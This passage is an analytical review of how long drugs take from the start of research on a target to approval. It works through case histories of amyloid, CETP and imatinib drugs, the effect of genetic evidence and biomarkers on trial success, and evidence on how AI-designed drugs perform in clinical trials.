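On a logarithmic scale, the running total of papers on a target usually follows an S-curve. It climbs slowly, then roughly exponentially, then slowly again. If *N* is the number published by year *t*, *L* the number that the curve eventually approaches, *r* the growth rate and *t*₀ the midpoint, then

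log N = log L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

The *initiation* point is where the curve accelerates most, and the *established* point is where it slows most. They fall 1.32/*r* years before and after the midpoint, respectively. For a target that will eventually have 10,000 papers, initiation comes at about 7 papers and the established point at about 1,400, when 86% of the papers are still to come.

Of the 138 drugs, 17 had no clearly identified target, and for another 19, the papers on the target did not fit the curve. For the remaining 102, the median initiation year was 1974. The median time from initiation was 25 years to the established point, 28 years to the drug's first trial (29 elsewhere in the paper) and 36 years to approval. The trials and review took a median of 8 years.

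Ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, took 36 years, exactly the median. Research on its target reached initiation in 1976, when geneticists were still looking for the rough location of the gene, and the FDA approved the drug in 2012. Sofosbuvir, a hepatitis C drug, took 27 years, from 1986 to 2013.

The lag is shorter when counted from a later event. McNamee and colleagues cite a study of first-in-class drugs, the first to work through a given target, that found a median lag of 22 years from the paper describing the target or the early compound. For the drugs in both studies, initiation came an average of 12 years before that paper. Vasan and colleagues also arrive at 22 years, with an average of 16 from a protein's discovery to its first trial as a target and 6 more to the first approval.

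The lag is longer in cancer. McNamee and Ledley (2017), in *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation*, found that drugs designed around a target and biological drugs such as antibodies were first approved an average of 44 years after initiation. They argue that this lag explains why the surge in American cancer funding in the 1970s produced so few new drugs at first.

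The 36-year median overstates the wait for a target's first drug because 49 of the 102 drugs were follow-ons to a first-in-class drug. The median year in which research on a drug's target began was 1968 for follow-ons and 1978 for first-in-class drugs.

### Whether it helps to wait for a mature target

The FDA approved none of the 102 drugs before the target's established point, and about seven in ten entered trials after it. Drugs that entered trials earlier took an average of 11.5 years to win approval, compared with 8.5 years for the rest. McNamee and colleagues suggest that researchers who understand a target better choose better compounds and design better trials.

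If no drug wins approval before the established point, part of the three-year difference is unavoidable, because a drug that enters trials eight years before that point must spend at least eight years in development. Starting early can still lead to earlier approval. If it works, a drug that enters trials four years sooner and takes three years longer is approved a year sooner.

The study did not include failed drugs, so it cannot show whether programmes that start early fail more often. McNamee and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that their data do not show that immaturity causes failure. In earlier work on gene therapies, monoclonal antibodies and drugs made from nucleotides, members of the same team found that the programmes begun early in each technology's growth all failed. The 19 drugs with a poor fit are another reason for caution, because some may act on young targets whose growth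 had not yet begun to slow, and those drugs are the most likely to break the pattern.

Research on a target can also follow a drug's approval. *Temporal trends in evidence supporting novel drug target discovery* covers 433 novel targets of drugs approved since 2000. Most kinds of evidence linking a target to a disease used to peak after the first approval, and began to peak before it only around 2015. Approval probably drew many researchers to the older targets, so the volume of published work is an imperfect guide to what a company knew when it began its trials.

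### From a target's first trial to its first drug

In *Clinical trials, progression-speed differentiating features and swiftness rule of the innovative targets*, Li, Li and colleagues (2019) started counting much later, at the first Phase I trial of any drug aimed at the target. They examined 89 targets whose first drug won FDA approval between 2004 and 2017. For every year from 1981, they recorded the most advanced phase that any drug for each target had reached.

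| Time from a target's first Phase I trial to its first approved drug | Share of the 89 targets |
|---|---|
| 5 years or less | 13.5% |
| 6 to 8 years | 21.3% |
| 9 to 10 years | 34.8% |
| More than 10 years | 30.3% |

The median target took 9 or 10 years, hardly longer than it takes to develop one successful drug. Either the first drug tried on these targets often succeeded, or the failed drugs were developed at the same time as the successful one.

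When drug projects overlap, a target can reach its first approval quickly despite many failures, as happened with hepatitis C. Only 2 of the 49 completed projects on the NS5B enzyme succeeded, yet Li and colleagues record 7 years from the target's first trial to its first approval. Even allowing for projects that ended before any human trial, companies could not have worked through that many failures one after another in 7 years.

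Seven years is probably too short. Idenix was testing valopicitabine, an NS5B drug it later dropped, in patients by 2005, eight years before sofosbuvir was approved. Old trials of failed drugs are easy to miss, and Li and colleagues had to estimate the starting date for 39 of the 89 targets, using typical lengths for the trial phases they could not find.

A few targets took a long time because nobody was working on them. CYP17A1, an enzyme that prostate cancer drugs block, went 20 years without trials between the first drug, ketoconazole, and the next, abiraterone.

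### Which failures these lags already include

These studies all start with approved drugs and look back, so they leave out every target that never yielded one, just as published development times leave out failed drugs.

Li and colleagues' sample is also more likely to leave out slow targets than fast ones. It includes a target that entered trials in 2005 only if that target led to an approved drug within about 12 years. Two of the most heavily funded targets of the period, amyloid-β in Alzheimer's disease and CETP in heart disease, had been in trials since about 2000, but they are not among the 89 targets because neither had an approved drug by 2017.

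Following drugs forward from their first trials avoids this problem. *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics Preceding Approval* followed 120 cancer drugs this way, and 13 won FDA approval within eight years. Those 13 included 5 of the 71 novel drugs and 8 of the other 49, but the numbers are too small to be sure that novel drugs are less likely to be approved.

Leaving out failed targets makes the lags too short. Multiplying the lags by a failure rate to correct for this would count many failures twice.

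| Lag | Typical length | Failures already included | Failures left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successful drug's first trial to its approval | 8 to 10.5 years | None | All earlier candidates |
| The first trial of any drug on a target to the target's first approval | 9 to 10 years | Earlier drugs on the same target | Other targets tried for the disease |
| The start of research on a target to a drug's approval | 36 years | Earlier drugs on the same target, and failed laboratory work | Other targets tried for the disease |

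The time multiplier of 5.8 for a team working alone applies only to a successful drug's own run time, so multiplying the 36-year lag by 5.8 to get 209 years would be a mistake. Most of the 36 years passed before the successful drug entered trials, and companies may have spent some of them testing other drugs on the same target.

The 36 years leave out failures on other targets, which can add to the wait for a treatment. For example, research on target A for a hypothetical disease begins in 1970, and every drug aimed at it has failed by 2005. Research on target B begins in 1980. Its first drug fails in 2004, and its second is approved in 2015. The recorded lag is 35 years, which already includes B's failed drug. Patients have waited 45 years since research on the disease began, so including target A adds 10 years. It does not add the full 35 years spent on A because research on B overlapped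 with 25 of them.

### Three classes of drug

Unlike medians, individual histories can show how failure and overlap combined. For each class of drug, the table compares the time from the first human trial of any drug in the class to the first approval with the time the approved drug itself took. For the amyloid drugs, it gives both the first approval and the first approval of a drug still on the market.

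| Drug | Class's first human trial | Drug's own first trial | First approval | Wait for the class | Drug's own run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab (amyloid) | About 2000 | 2011 | June 2021 | 21 years | 10 years |
| Lecanemab (amyloid) | About 2000 | 2010 | January 2023 | 23 years | 12 years |
| Obicetrapib (CETP) | 1999 | 2013 or earlier | September 2026 | 27 years | At least 13 years |
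| Imatinib (BCR-ABL) | 1998 | 1998 | May 2001 | 3 years | 3 years |

For amyloid and CETP, the drug class took about twice as long to develop as the successful drug. This is close to the 2.2 multiplier calculated for one new attempt a year, and well below 5.8.

### Amyloid drugs for Alzheimer's disease

People with Alzheimer's disease have plaques of the protein amyloid-β in their brains. The first treatment designed to clear them was AN-1792, a vaccine from the Irish company Elan that prompted the immune system to attack the protein. Small trials began around 2000, and a Phase II trial enrolled 372 patients in 2001. Elan stopped the injections in January 2002 because some patients had developed brain inflammation, which eventually affected 18 of the roughly 300 who received the vaccine.

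Researchers later examined the brains of eight deceased patients who had received the vaccine in an earlier trial. Some of the brains had almost no plaques left, but seven of the eight patients had severe dementia before they died. Either the vaccine had come too late to help, or clearing plaques did not treat the disease.

Companies then turned to antibodies made outside the body, which leave the patient's own immune response out of it and which doctors can stop giving if side effects appear. These are the main late-stage trials:

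| Drug | Trials | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bapineuzumab | Two Phase III trials, 2012 | 2,452 | No benefit |
| Solanezumab | EXPEDITION 1 and 2, 2012 | 2,052 | Missed their main goals, with a hint of benefit in mild disease |
| Solanezumab | EXPEDITION3, 2016 | 2,129 | No significant benefit in mild disease |
| Aducanumab | EMERGE and ENGAGE, stopped in 2019 | 3,285 | At the high dose, decline was 22% slower in EMERGE and no slower in ENGAGE |
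| Gantenerumab | GRADUATE I and II, 2022 | 1,965 | No significant benefit |
| Lecanemab | Clarity AD, 2022 | 1,795 | Decline was 27% slower |
| Donanemab | TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, 2023 | 1,736 | Decline was 29% slower |

If bapineuzumab had worked, it would probably have won approval in about 2013. By that measure, the failure of the early antibodies delayed an approved antibody by about eight years counting to aducanumab, or ten counting to lecanemab.

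The delay would have been longer if the drugs' trials had not overlapped. Lecanemab's first trial, for example, began in 2010, two years before bapineuzumab failed. AN-1792 was in trials for about two years, bapineuzumab for at least seven, and solanezumab for at least ten before EXPEDITION3 failed. If one team had tested those three in turn and then spent 12 years on lecanemab, the wait would have been at least 31 years instead of 23.

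Because the trials overlapped, companies also repeated mistakes before they could learn from them. The early Phase III trials did not require a brain scan to confirm that patients had amyloid. More than a third of the scanned bapineuzumab patients without the main risk gene had little or none. Concern about brain swelling also kept the doses low, so the drug removed little plaque. Later trials confirmed amyloid first, enrolled people at an earlier stage of the disease and used antibodies that cleared most of the plaque.

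Much of the time before lecanemab's first trial also went into learning. In 2001, a Swedish team reported that a mutation in one family makes amyloid-β form unusually many small, soluble clumps. Developing lecanemab from that finding and getting it ready for patients took about nine years. AN-1792 was already in trials when the finding was published, so even an immediate restart in 2002 could not have begun with lecanemab. These nine years overlap with the years lost to failure, so adding the two together would overstate the delay.

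Lecanemab nearly counted as a failure. Its Phase II trial, with 856 patients, missed its main goal at 12 months. The developers continued the trial to 18 months as planned, saw slower decline at the highest dose, and went on to Phase III.

Researchers still disagree about the benefit of these drugs. The FDA approved aducanumab because it removed amyloid, against the view of its own advisory committee, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it would discontinue the drug. The evidence for lecanemab is stronger. Over 18 months, patients who received it worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning, compared with 1.66 for those on placebo. Some researchers object that the 0.45-point difference is too small to notice, since proposed thresholds for a meaningful change in one patient are around one to two points. Others reply that thresholds for individual patients shouldn't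 be used to judge an average difference between groups, and that slower decline could add up over several years. No placebo-controlled trial has yet run long enough to show whether it does.

The harms are clearer. Brain scans showed swelling in 12.6% of patients on lecanemab and 24.0% of those on donanemab, compared with about 2% on placebo, though most patients with swelling had no symptoms. The European Medicines Agency's expert committee rejected lecanemab in July 2024, judging that the benefit did not outweigh such risks. In November it recommended the drug for a narrower group that excluded patients with the highest genetic risk of swelling and bleeding. If the benefit is too small to matter, the class has been in trials for about 26 years without producing a useful treatment.

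### CETP inhibitors for heart disease

CETP is a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. Drugs that block it, called CETP inhibitors, raise HDL cholesterol, which tends to be high in people with healthy hearts. Most also lower LDL cholesterol, which contributes to heart attacks. Pfizer first gave the CETP inhibitor torcetrapib to people in 1999. Five companies have since taken a CETP inhibitor into a large trial to test whether it prevents heart attacks and other cardiovascular events.

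| Drug and company | Trial | Patients | End of trial or development | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib, Pfizer | ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | December 2006 | 93 deaths, compared with 59 in the control group |
| Dalcetrapib, Roche | dal-OUTCOMES | 15,871 | May 2012 | No effect on cardiovascular events |
| Evacetrapib, Lilly | ACCELERATE | 12,092 | October 2015 | No effect on cardiovascular events |
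| Anacetrapib, Merck | REVEAL | 30,449 | October 2017 | 9% fewer major coronary events |
| Obicetrapib, NewAmsterdam Pharma | PREVAIL | More than 9,500 | Still running | Interim result expected in early 2027 |

Researchers learned something different from each failure. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, but later CETP inhibitors largely did not, so the problem probably lay in the molecule rather than the target. Dalcetrapib raised HDL by about a third and left LDL almost unchanged. Its failure, along with genetic studies, suggested that raising HDL does little to protect the heart. Evacetrapib lowered LDL by about 31% on standard tests, but patients took it for only about two years. REVEAL, which followed patients for about four years, found a modest benefit.

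Merck nevertheless decided in 2017 not to seek approval for anacetrapib, so it counts as a failure in success-rate statistics.

Development of obicetrapib was also interrupted. A Phase II trial with 364 patients began in 2013. Amgen bought the drug's developer in 2015 and dropped the drug two years later, and NewAmsterdam took it over in 2020. The development time of at least 13 years therefore includes almost three years when work had stopped because of a business decision.

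The European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended approving obicetrapib on 23 July 2026, according to the agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation) Ubeslo* (2026). The European Commission gave the drug its first approval anywhere in September, as Menarini Group and NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) announced. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, approved it in November, according to its *Obicetrapib approved to lower LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia* (2026).

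European approval rests on trials in which obicetrapib lowered LDL by up to 40% on its own and by about 50% with ezetimibe, an older cholesterol drug. NewAmsterdam Pharma began PREVAIL in March 2022 and expects the interim result in the first quarter of 2027, according to its third-quarter report (2026). Obicetrapib has won approval without yet passing PREVAIL, the kind of trial that torcetrapib, dalcetrapib and evacetrapib failed. If PREVAIL shows no benefit, the approvals will look like a poor endpoint for measuring how long the target took.

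Torcetrapib could have reached the market in about 2008 if ILLUMINATE had succeeded, so the class was delayed by about 18 years. Roughly half of that delay came before REVEAL showed that a CETP inhibitor could prevent coronary events, and the rest came after Merck's decision, while obicetrapib changed owners and went through Phase III.

The delay would have been much longer if the drugs' trials had not overlapped. Torcetrapib was in human trials for about 7 years, dalcetrapib for at least 10, evacetrapib for at least 5, anacetrapib for at least 9 and obicetrapib for 13. Testing them one after another would have taken at least 44 years instead of 27.

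The years spent learning are harder to separate out, because the main thing companies learned changed their goal. They set out to raise HDL and ended up selling a drug that lowers LDL. Torcetrapib already lowered LDL by about 25%, so a company with today's understanding of cholesterol could have set out to lower LDL in 1999, but it would still have needed a molecule that did not raise blood pressure.

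### Imatinib

Imatinib treats chronic myeloid leukaemia, a cancer of the blood. In almost every patient, two chromosomes have swapped pieces, creating a gene for an abnormal protein, BCR-ABL, that keeps white blood cells multiplying. By 1990, researchers had shown that the BCR-ABL gene could cause a similar leukaemia in mice. The company that became Novartis developed imatinib to block the protein.

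The first patient took imatinib in June 1998. In the Phase I trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients with early-stage disease who received at least 300 milligrams a day. Three Phase II trials then enrolled 1,027 patients, and the FDA approved the drug in May 2001, less than three years after the first dose. At that point, a Phase III trial with 1,106 newly diagnosed patients was still running. In that trial, after 18 months, doctors could no longer find the abnormal chromosome in an estimated 76% of patients on imatinib, compared with 15% on the older treatment.

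No earlier BCR-ABL drug had failed in trials, so the wait for the class was only as long as this drug's own development, and overlapping drug programs could not have shortened it. Doctors could also confirm that each patient had the target and see from blood tests within weeks whether the drug was working. An amyloid trial, by contrast, takes 18 months to show a small difference between groups.

Li and colleagues found a similar advantage for targets with a biomarker, a measurable sign that helps doctors choose the right patients. Of the 14 targets with a biomarker, 10 led to a drug within eight years of the first trial, compared with 21 of the other 75.

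Even when researchers know the cause of a disease, finding an effective treatment can take decades. Researchers identified the gene behind Huntington's disease in 1993. In 2021, Roche stopped dosing patients in a 791-person Phase III trial of tominersen, a drug that lowers production of the harmful protein, because the benefits did not outweigh the risks.

Imatinib was also slow to develop if we count from the first clue, an abnormal chromosome that two researchers in Philadelphia noticed in patients' cells in 1960. It took until 1973 to work out that two chromosomes had swapped pieces, and until the mid-1980s to identify the protein that results. The first trial came 38 years after the first clue, and approval came three years later. The total of 41 years is five more than the median time from initiation that McNamee and colleagues found.

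## What reduces the time lost to failure

Imatinib reached patients quickly because the first drug aimed at its target worked. Developers can make that more likely by choosing better targets, better-matched patients or better molecules. The number of years they save depends partly on the phase in which they prevent failures.

### Why a better Phase II saves more time than a better Phase I

For a team that tests one candidate at a time, the expected wait is the average length of an attempt divided by the likelihood of approval, *A*/*P*. Written out phase by phase, it is

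W = d₁/(p₁p₂p₃p₄) + d₂/(p₂p₃p₄) + d₃/(p₃p₄) + d₄/p₄.

Each term is the total time the team spends in one phase, such as the 23.8 years in Phase II on BIO's figures.

The Phase I pass rate, p₁, appears only in the first term. If it rises, the team needs fewer candidates to get one into Phase II, but candidates still fail in Phase II as often as before, so the time spent there stays at 23.8 years. The Phase II pass rate, p₂, appears in the first two terms, so raising it saves time in both Phase I and Phase II. The table compares improvements of about the same proportion in each phase.

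| Change | Likelihood of approval | Expected wait | Expected wait if nothing failed in that phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 61 years | |
| Phase I pass rate rises from 52% to 80% | 12.1% | 51 years | 47 years |
| Phase II pass rate rises from 28.9% to 45% | 12.3% | 42 years | 23 years |
| Phase III pass rate rises from 57.8% to 90% | 12.3% | 40 years | 36 years |

All three changes raise the likelihood of approval to about 12%, but a higher Phase II pass rate saves 19 years, while a higher Phase I rate saves only 10. A higher Phase III rate saves slightly more than a higher Phase II rate, but it has less room to improve, since it cannot double and the Phase II rate could more than triple.

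The wait can also get shorter when the Phase I pass rate falls. If researchers caught half of the Phase II failures in Phase I instead, the Phase I pass rate would drop to 34% and the Phase II rate would rise to 45%. The wait would fall to 52 years, even though no more drugs would succeed. If laboratory tests rejected the same candidates before they entered trials, the wait would fall to 47 years.

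These differences mostly disappear when companies work in parallel, because the wait then depends on the likelihood of approval and the length of a successful run. With one new attempt a year, each of the three improvements cuts the wait from 23 years to about 19. With ten a year, each saves about half a year. The cost still differs, because an approval takes an average of 6.6 entries into Phase II if only Phase I improves, but 4.2 if only Phase II improves.

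### Genetic evidence for the target

A drug aimed at the wrong target usually fails in Phase II or III, so evidence about the target should help at stages where avoiding failure saves a lot of time. Human genetics can provide this evidence, because some people are born with a gene variant that makes a protein more or less active. If they get a disease more or less often than other people, the protein probably plays a part in causing it, and researchers learn this without giving anyone a drug.

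Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, estimated how much genetic evidence improves a drug's odds of success. They compared 29,476 pairings of a drug target with a disease, taken from Citeline's Pharmaprojects database, with records that link genes to diseases and other traits. A pairing had genetic support if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar trait, and 2,166 pairings (7.3%) did. For each phase, they divided the success rate of pairings with support by the rate of those without it, then multiplied these ratios together.

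Pairings with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market. The ratio was 3.7 for evidence from Mendelian diseases, which a fault in a single gene can cause. For common diseases, researchers use genome-wide association studies, which scan the DNA of many people for variants that are more frequent in those with the disease. These studies usually find variants with small effects, and it is often unclear which nearby gene is responsible. The ratio varied with confidence about which gene was responsible, but not detectably with the size of the variant's effect.

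In most disease areas, genetic support helped most in Phases II and III and least in Phase I. If genetic support caused all of the 2.6-fold advantage, and Phases II and III contributed equally to it, the single team's wait would fall from 61 years to about 26.

The true effect could be smaller. A pairing counts as a success if any drug for it reaches the market, so a target that attracts ten companies gets ten chances. If genetically supported targets attract more companies, the ratio overstates the advantage for a single programme.

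Most of the genetic evidence was also found after the programmes had begun, so it could not have biased the results by leading companies to put extra money into the drugs it supported. But later evidence can be biased in another way, because a successful drug may prompt geneticists to study its target. *Human genetics as a model for target validation* raises this problem in discussing an earlier study, but notes that the success ratio was still 1.8 when that study used only genome-wide scans. These scans search all genes, so a drug's success has less influence on what they find.

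A better check is whether genetic evidence predicts later outcomes. King, Davis and Degner (2019) did this at the drug company AbbVie in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, and the association held for Mendelian evidence. But *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* cautions that the historical studies did not single out programmes that companies had started because of genetics, so it is unclear how much a company gains by choosing targets based on genetic evidence.

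Few companies seem to have tried to choose drug targets using genetic evidence. Among pairings of a gene with a disease in active trials, 4.8% had genetic support, compared with 4.2% of those that companies had dropped, and the difference could be chance. Minikel and colleagues estimate that only 1.1% of all genetically supported pairings have reached human trials.

However, not all of the other 98.9% are good drug targets. For type 2 diabetes, 4 of the 19 genes with Mendelian evidence are targets of approved drugs, but only 3 of the 862 genes from genome-wide studies are drug targets that lack Mendelian evidence. For some of those genes, a drug may need to increase a protein's activity, which is often harder than blocking it. The benefit is also slow to arrive, as programmes that started from a genetic finding took an average of 13 years from the finding to reach a first trial and 21 years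 to reach approval.

Other features of a target may also predict success. According to Business Today's *AI biotech without humans?*, researchers at Stanford used AI agents to catalogue about 50,000 past trials. Drugs were 40% more likely to move from Phase I to Phase II, and 48% more likely to reach the market, if their target was active mainly in one type of cell and tended to be either on or off. If both figures count from Phase I, nearly all of the advantage comes in that phase (1.48 / 1.40 = 1.06), where avoiding a failure saves the least time. Like the genetic studies, this one looked for patterns in historical data.

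### Biomarkers for choosing patients

A drug with the right target can still fail if most people in the trial have a form of the disease that does not depend on that target. Suppose a drug helps one patient in four and does nothing for the others. In a trial that enrols everyone, the average benefit is a quarter of the benefit among those who respond. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so this trial would need about 16 times as many people as a trial of responders alone. A biomarker that identifies responders in advance makes the smaller trial possible.

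Wong and colleagues compared trials that used biomarkers to select patients with trials that did not, for the years 2005 to 2015:

| | Pass Phase I | Pass Phase II | Phase III to approval | Likelihood of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases, no biomarker | 34.7% | 26.8% | 59.0% | 5.5% |
| All diseases, with biomarker | 44.5% | 38.6% | 60.2% | 10.3% |
| Cancer, no biomarker | 28.0% | 17.4% | 33.6% | 1.6% |
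| Cancer, with biomarker | 43.5% | 38.8% | 63.6% | 10.7% |

The comparison across all diseases is misleading because 94% of the Phase I results with a biomarker came from cancer. More than half of the drugs in the group without biomarkers treat other diseases, where drugs succeed more often. Among cancer drugs alone, the likelihood of approval was more than six times as high with a biomarker as without one. There were too few biomarker trials in other diseases to support a conclusion.

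*Does biomarker use in oncology improve clinical trial failure risk?* followed 745 drugs for breast, lung, skin and bowel cancer through trials between 1998 and 2017. It used a Markov model, which estimates how likely a drug is to move from each stage to the next. Drugs with a biomarker were approved at nearly five times the rate of drugs without one, and at 12 times the rate in breast cancer.

Biomarkers probably explain only part of such large differences. A company can select patients by a tumour mutation only if it knows that the mutation matters, and a drug aimed at a well-understood mutation would have better odds even without the biomarker. A company may also add a biomarker after early results show which patients respond, so drugs that already look promising are more likely to have one.

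The 10.7% figure also combines the Phase I results of some drugs with the Phase III results of others, because only 7.1% of the programmes that used biomarkers used them in every phase. There were only 77 Phase III results for cancer drugs with a biomarker.

The measured advantage of biomarkers also depends on which trials count as biomarker trials. When Wong and colleagues included trials testing whether a new biomarker worked, the overall advantage disappeared. The study of 745 cancer drugs found that even exploratory biomarkers seemed to help. Both results are compatible with proven biomarkers being useful, but they conflict on what a company gains by trying a new one.

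### AstraZeneca's selection rules

The drug company AstraZeneca changed how it chose drugs and later reported much better results. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviewed the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 and presented a "5R" framework based on them: the right target, right tissue, right safety, right patient and right commercial potential. AstraZeneca also tried to build a culture in which teams looked for reasons to stop weak projects instead of reasons to continue them.

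At one company, the share of drug candidates that reached the end of Phase III, counted from their selection for development before any human trial, rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. This is one of the largest improvements any company has reported, but there was no comparison group. According to *Six decades of evidence*, the company changed its target validation, patient selection, biomarkers, safety assessment and dose modelling over the same period, so it is unclear from the figures which change helped.

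Some of the improvement might have happened without the new rules. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that before the change, AstraZeneca was taking more compounds into late-stage development than its competitors, and more of them were failing there. A company that starts from an unusually bad period will tend to improve even if it changes nothing. The article also points out that the later results cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug. If AstraZeneca moved towards easier targets, its success rate could rise without shortening the wait for treatments for diseases with no proven target.

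The 19% also covers too short a period to follow many drugs from start to finish. The three phases take 9.2 years by BIO's figures, so few candidates chosen in 2012 would have completed Phase III by 2016. The figure probably combines early results from newer drugs with late results from older ones, which entered development under the old rules.

### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

Companies use AI in drug discovery mainly to choose targets and design molecules. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024) was the first analysis of how the resulting drugs did in trials. It covered companies built around AI, found a Phase I success rate of 80–90%, and concluded that AI is good at designing or identifying molecules with drug-like properties. According to *Clinical Potential of AI in Drug Discovery and Development*, that rate comes from 21 successes among the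 24 molecules that had completed Phase I by December 2023.

The Phase II success rate was about 40%, and news reports differ on whether that is an improvement. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* treats it as an improvement over an industry average of 29%. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* calls it comparable to traditional development.

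The two reports use different baselines. The 29% matches BIO's rate for 2011–2020, which counts programmes. The AI analysis counted molecules, so it is fairer to compare it with a rate for lead indications. Hay and colleagues' Phase II success rate for lead indications was 39.5%, almost the same as the AI figure. Their Phase I rate was 66.5%. If AI drugs had that rate, the probability of at least 21 of 24 succeeding would be only about 2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the Phase I result.

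However, Phase I may have been easier for the 24 molecules. Before 2020, most AI drugs in trials were existing drugs repurposed for a new disease. Any repurposed drugs among the 24 would have entered Phase I with a known safety record.

IQVIA's comparison in 2026 used a better-matched control group. Roland reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a Phase I success rate of 75% over the latest three years, well above the rate for other programmes at companies of the same type and size. In Phase II, the two groups did about equally well, and too few AI-enabled programmes had finished Phase III to compare. IQVIA included only programmes whose use of AI it had verified, which makes the sample more reliable but small. Industry-wide success rates did not change from the previous year.

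The lack of a Phase II advantage makes sense given how companies use AI. In most of IQVIA's programmes, AI designed a molecule for a known target. A better molecule may be safer or easier to absorb, which helps in Phase I, but it cannot make up for a target that plays no role in the disease. Fewer programmes used AI to find the target, a use that could do more to prevent Phase II failures.

### The claim of 45% against 29% in Phase II

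The business news site PYMNTS made a more favourable claim in 2026, reporting that 45% of drugs from AI-native biotechs (companies built around AI from the start) advance from Phase II, compared with 29% across the industry. It added that the clinical data were limited.

The origin of the 45% is uncertain. It may be an update of a comparison by PitchBook, a company that sells data to investors, that used the same 29% baseline. Wright, DeGagne and colleagues (2025), in PitchBook's *2026 Healthcare Outlook*, suggest that AI may be doubling historical success rates in trials. BioSpace reports that PitchBook found a Phase II success rate of 40% and that AI-focused companies had completed only 10 trials. If those were the Phase II trials, which seems likely because many more AI drugs had completed Phase I, four succeeded. One more successful trial would make it five out of 11, or 45%.

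Ten trials are too few to show that AI drugs succeed more often, because even at the industry's 29% success rate, at least four of ten would succeed about a third of the time. The 29% baseline also has the problem described earlier if the AI figure counts each drug only once. IQVIA's finding of no difference is more credible than the 45% figure because the two groups it compares are more alike, but its sample is also too small to rule out a modest advantage for AI drugs.

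Whether AI improves Phase II matters more for the wait than the exact Phase I rate. These estimates keep BIO's other pass rates and phase lengths:

| Assumption | Phase I | Phase II | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIO's average | 52% | 28.9% | 61 years |
| AI improves only Phase I, as IQVIA found | 75% | 28.9% | 52 years |
| AI also improves Phase II, as PYMNTS reports | 75% | 45% | 36 years |

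So far, most observers see no improvement beyond Phase I. Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, describe a peer-reviewed paper in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* that calls AI's clinical impact "disappointingly limited" and finds that AI-derived drugs face the same Phase II bottleneck as other drugs. Stańczak and Niazi (2026), in *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, are optimistic about designing molecules for difficult cancer targets, but also write that AI has not yet reduced clinical attrition. Ren Feng, co-chief executive of the AI drug company Insilico Medicine, told City News Service that AI drugs have not yet shown a higher clinical success rate, mainly because too few have completed late-stage development.

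AI could still shorten the wait by helping teams start over faster after a failure. According to BioSpace, Insilico took 12 to 18 months to go from starting a project to having a candidate for preclinical development, compared with a typical 2.5 to 4 years. If a team had to repeat this work after each of its 11.7 expected failures, saving two years each time would shorten the wait by 23 years, more than twice what a better Phase I would save. Companies that already have another candidate ready would gain much less.

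### Predicting failures before a trial

Some companies use AI to predict which trials will fail, so that sponsors can avoid running them. The Danish start-up BioinvestGPT shared forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Five of the first six forecasts were correct, including one that Novartis's muscular dystrophy drug del-desiran would fail. The other wrongly predicted that Novartis's heart drug pelacarsen would succeed.

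Making the forecasts in advance rules out hindsight, but there were only six, and someone tossing a coin would get at least five of six right about 11% of the time. Andy Plump, head of research at Takeda, told Reuters that he does not think AI is close to making definitive predictions.

A prediction tool must also avoid rejecting drugs that would work. If a tool rejected half of all Phase II failures before they entered trials, it would cut the single team's wait from 61 years to 47. But if it also rejected half of the drugs that would have won approval, the wait would rise to 83 years. Such mistakes are hard to discover because nobody tests a drug after the tool rejects it.

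### Rentosertib, zasocitinib and what counts as AI-discovered

As of mid-November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Two drugs in late development show how differently companies use AI.

Insilico's rentosertib treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company says AI identified the target, a protein called TNIK, and designed the molecule. In a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The first patient in Phase III received the drug in September 2026. The trial will follow about 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for a year, and the main results should arrive around October 2029.

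Because AI also chose the target, rentosertib is a more direct test of whether AI can prevent Phase II and III failures than a drug with a well-known target. But one success would be weak evidence about the failure rate, and other attempts have gone badly. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) gives the example of Verge Genomics, whose AI-identified drug for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial.

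Takeda's zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is closer to approval. In two Phase III trials, 69% to 71% of patients taking it had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The FDA is reviewing it and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

Zasocitinib's success in Phase III may owe more to genetic evidence about its target than to AI. According to Plump, human genetics pointed to the target, an enzyme called TYK2, and machine learning helped to refine the molecule. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, used physics-based simulation together with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Some people will call zasocitinib the first AI-discovered drug if the FDA approves it, but Nimbus's head of research and development, Peter Tummino, has rejected the label "first AI-approved drug" for a compound that dates from 2020, AIAIAI.FYI reports.

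There is no agreed definition of an AI-discovered drug, and with so few results, the choice of definition can change the success rate considerably. If four of ten drugs have succeeded, excluding one success because AI played too small a part lowers the rate from 40% to 33%. Companies also have more reason to advertise their use of AI when a drug does well, so a count that relies on their descriptions will probably make AI look better than it is.

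## How often AI systems fail between a promising result and routine use

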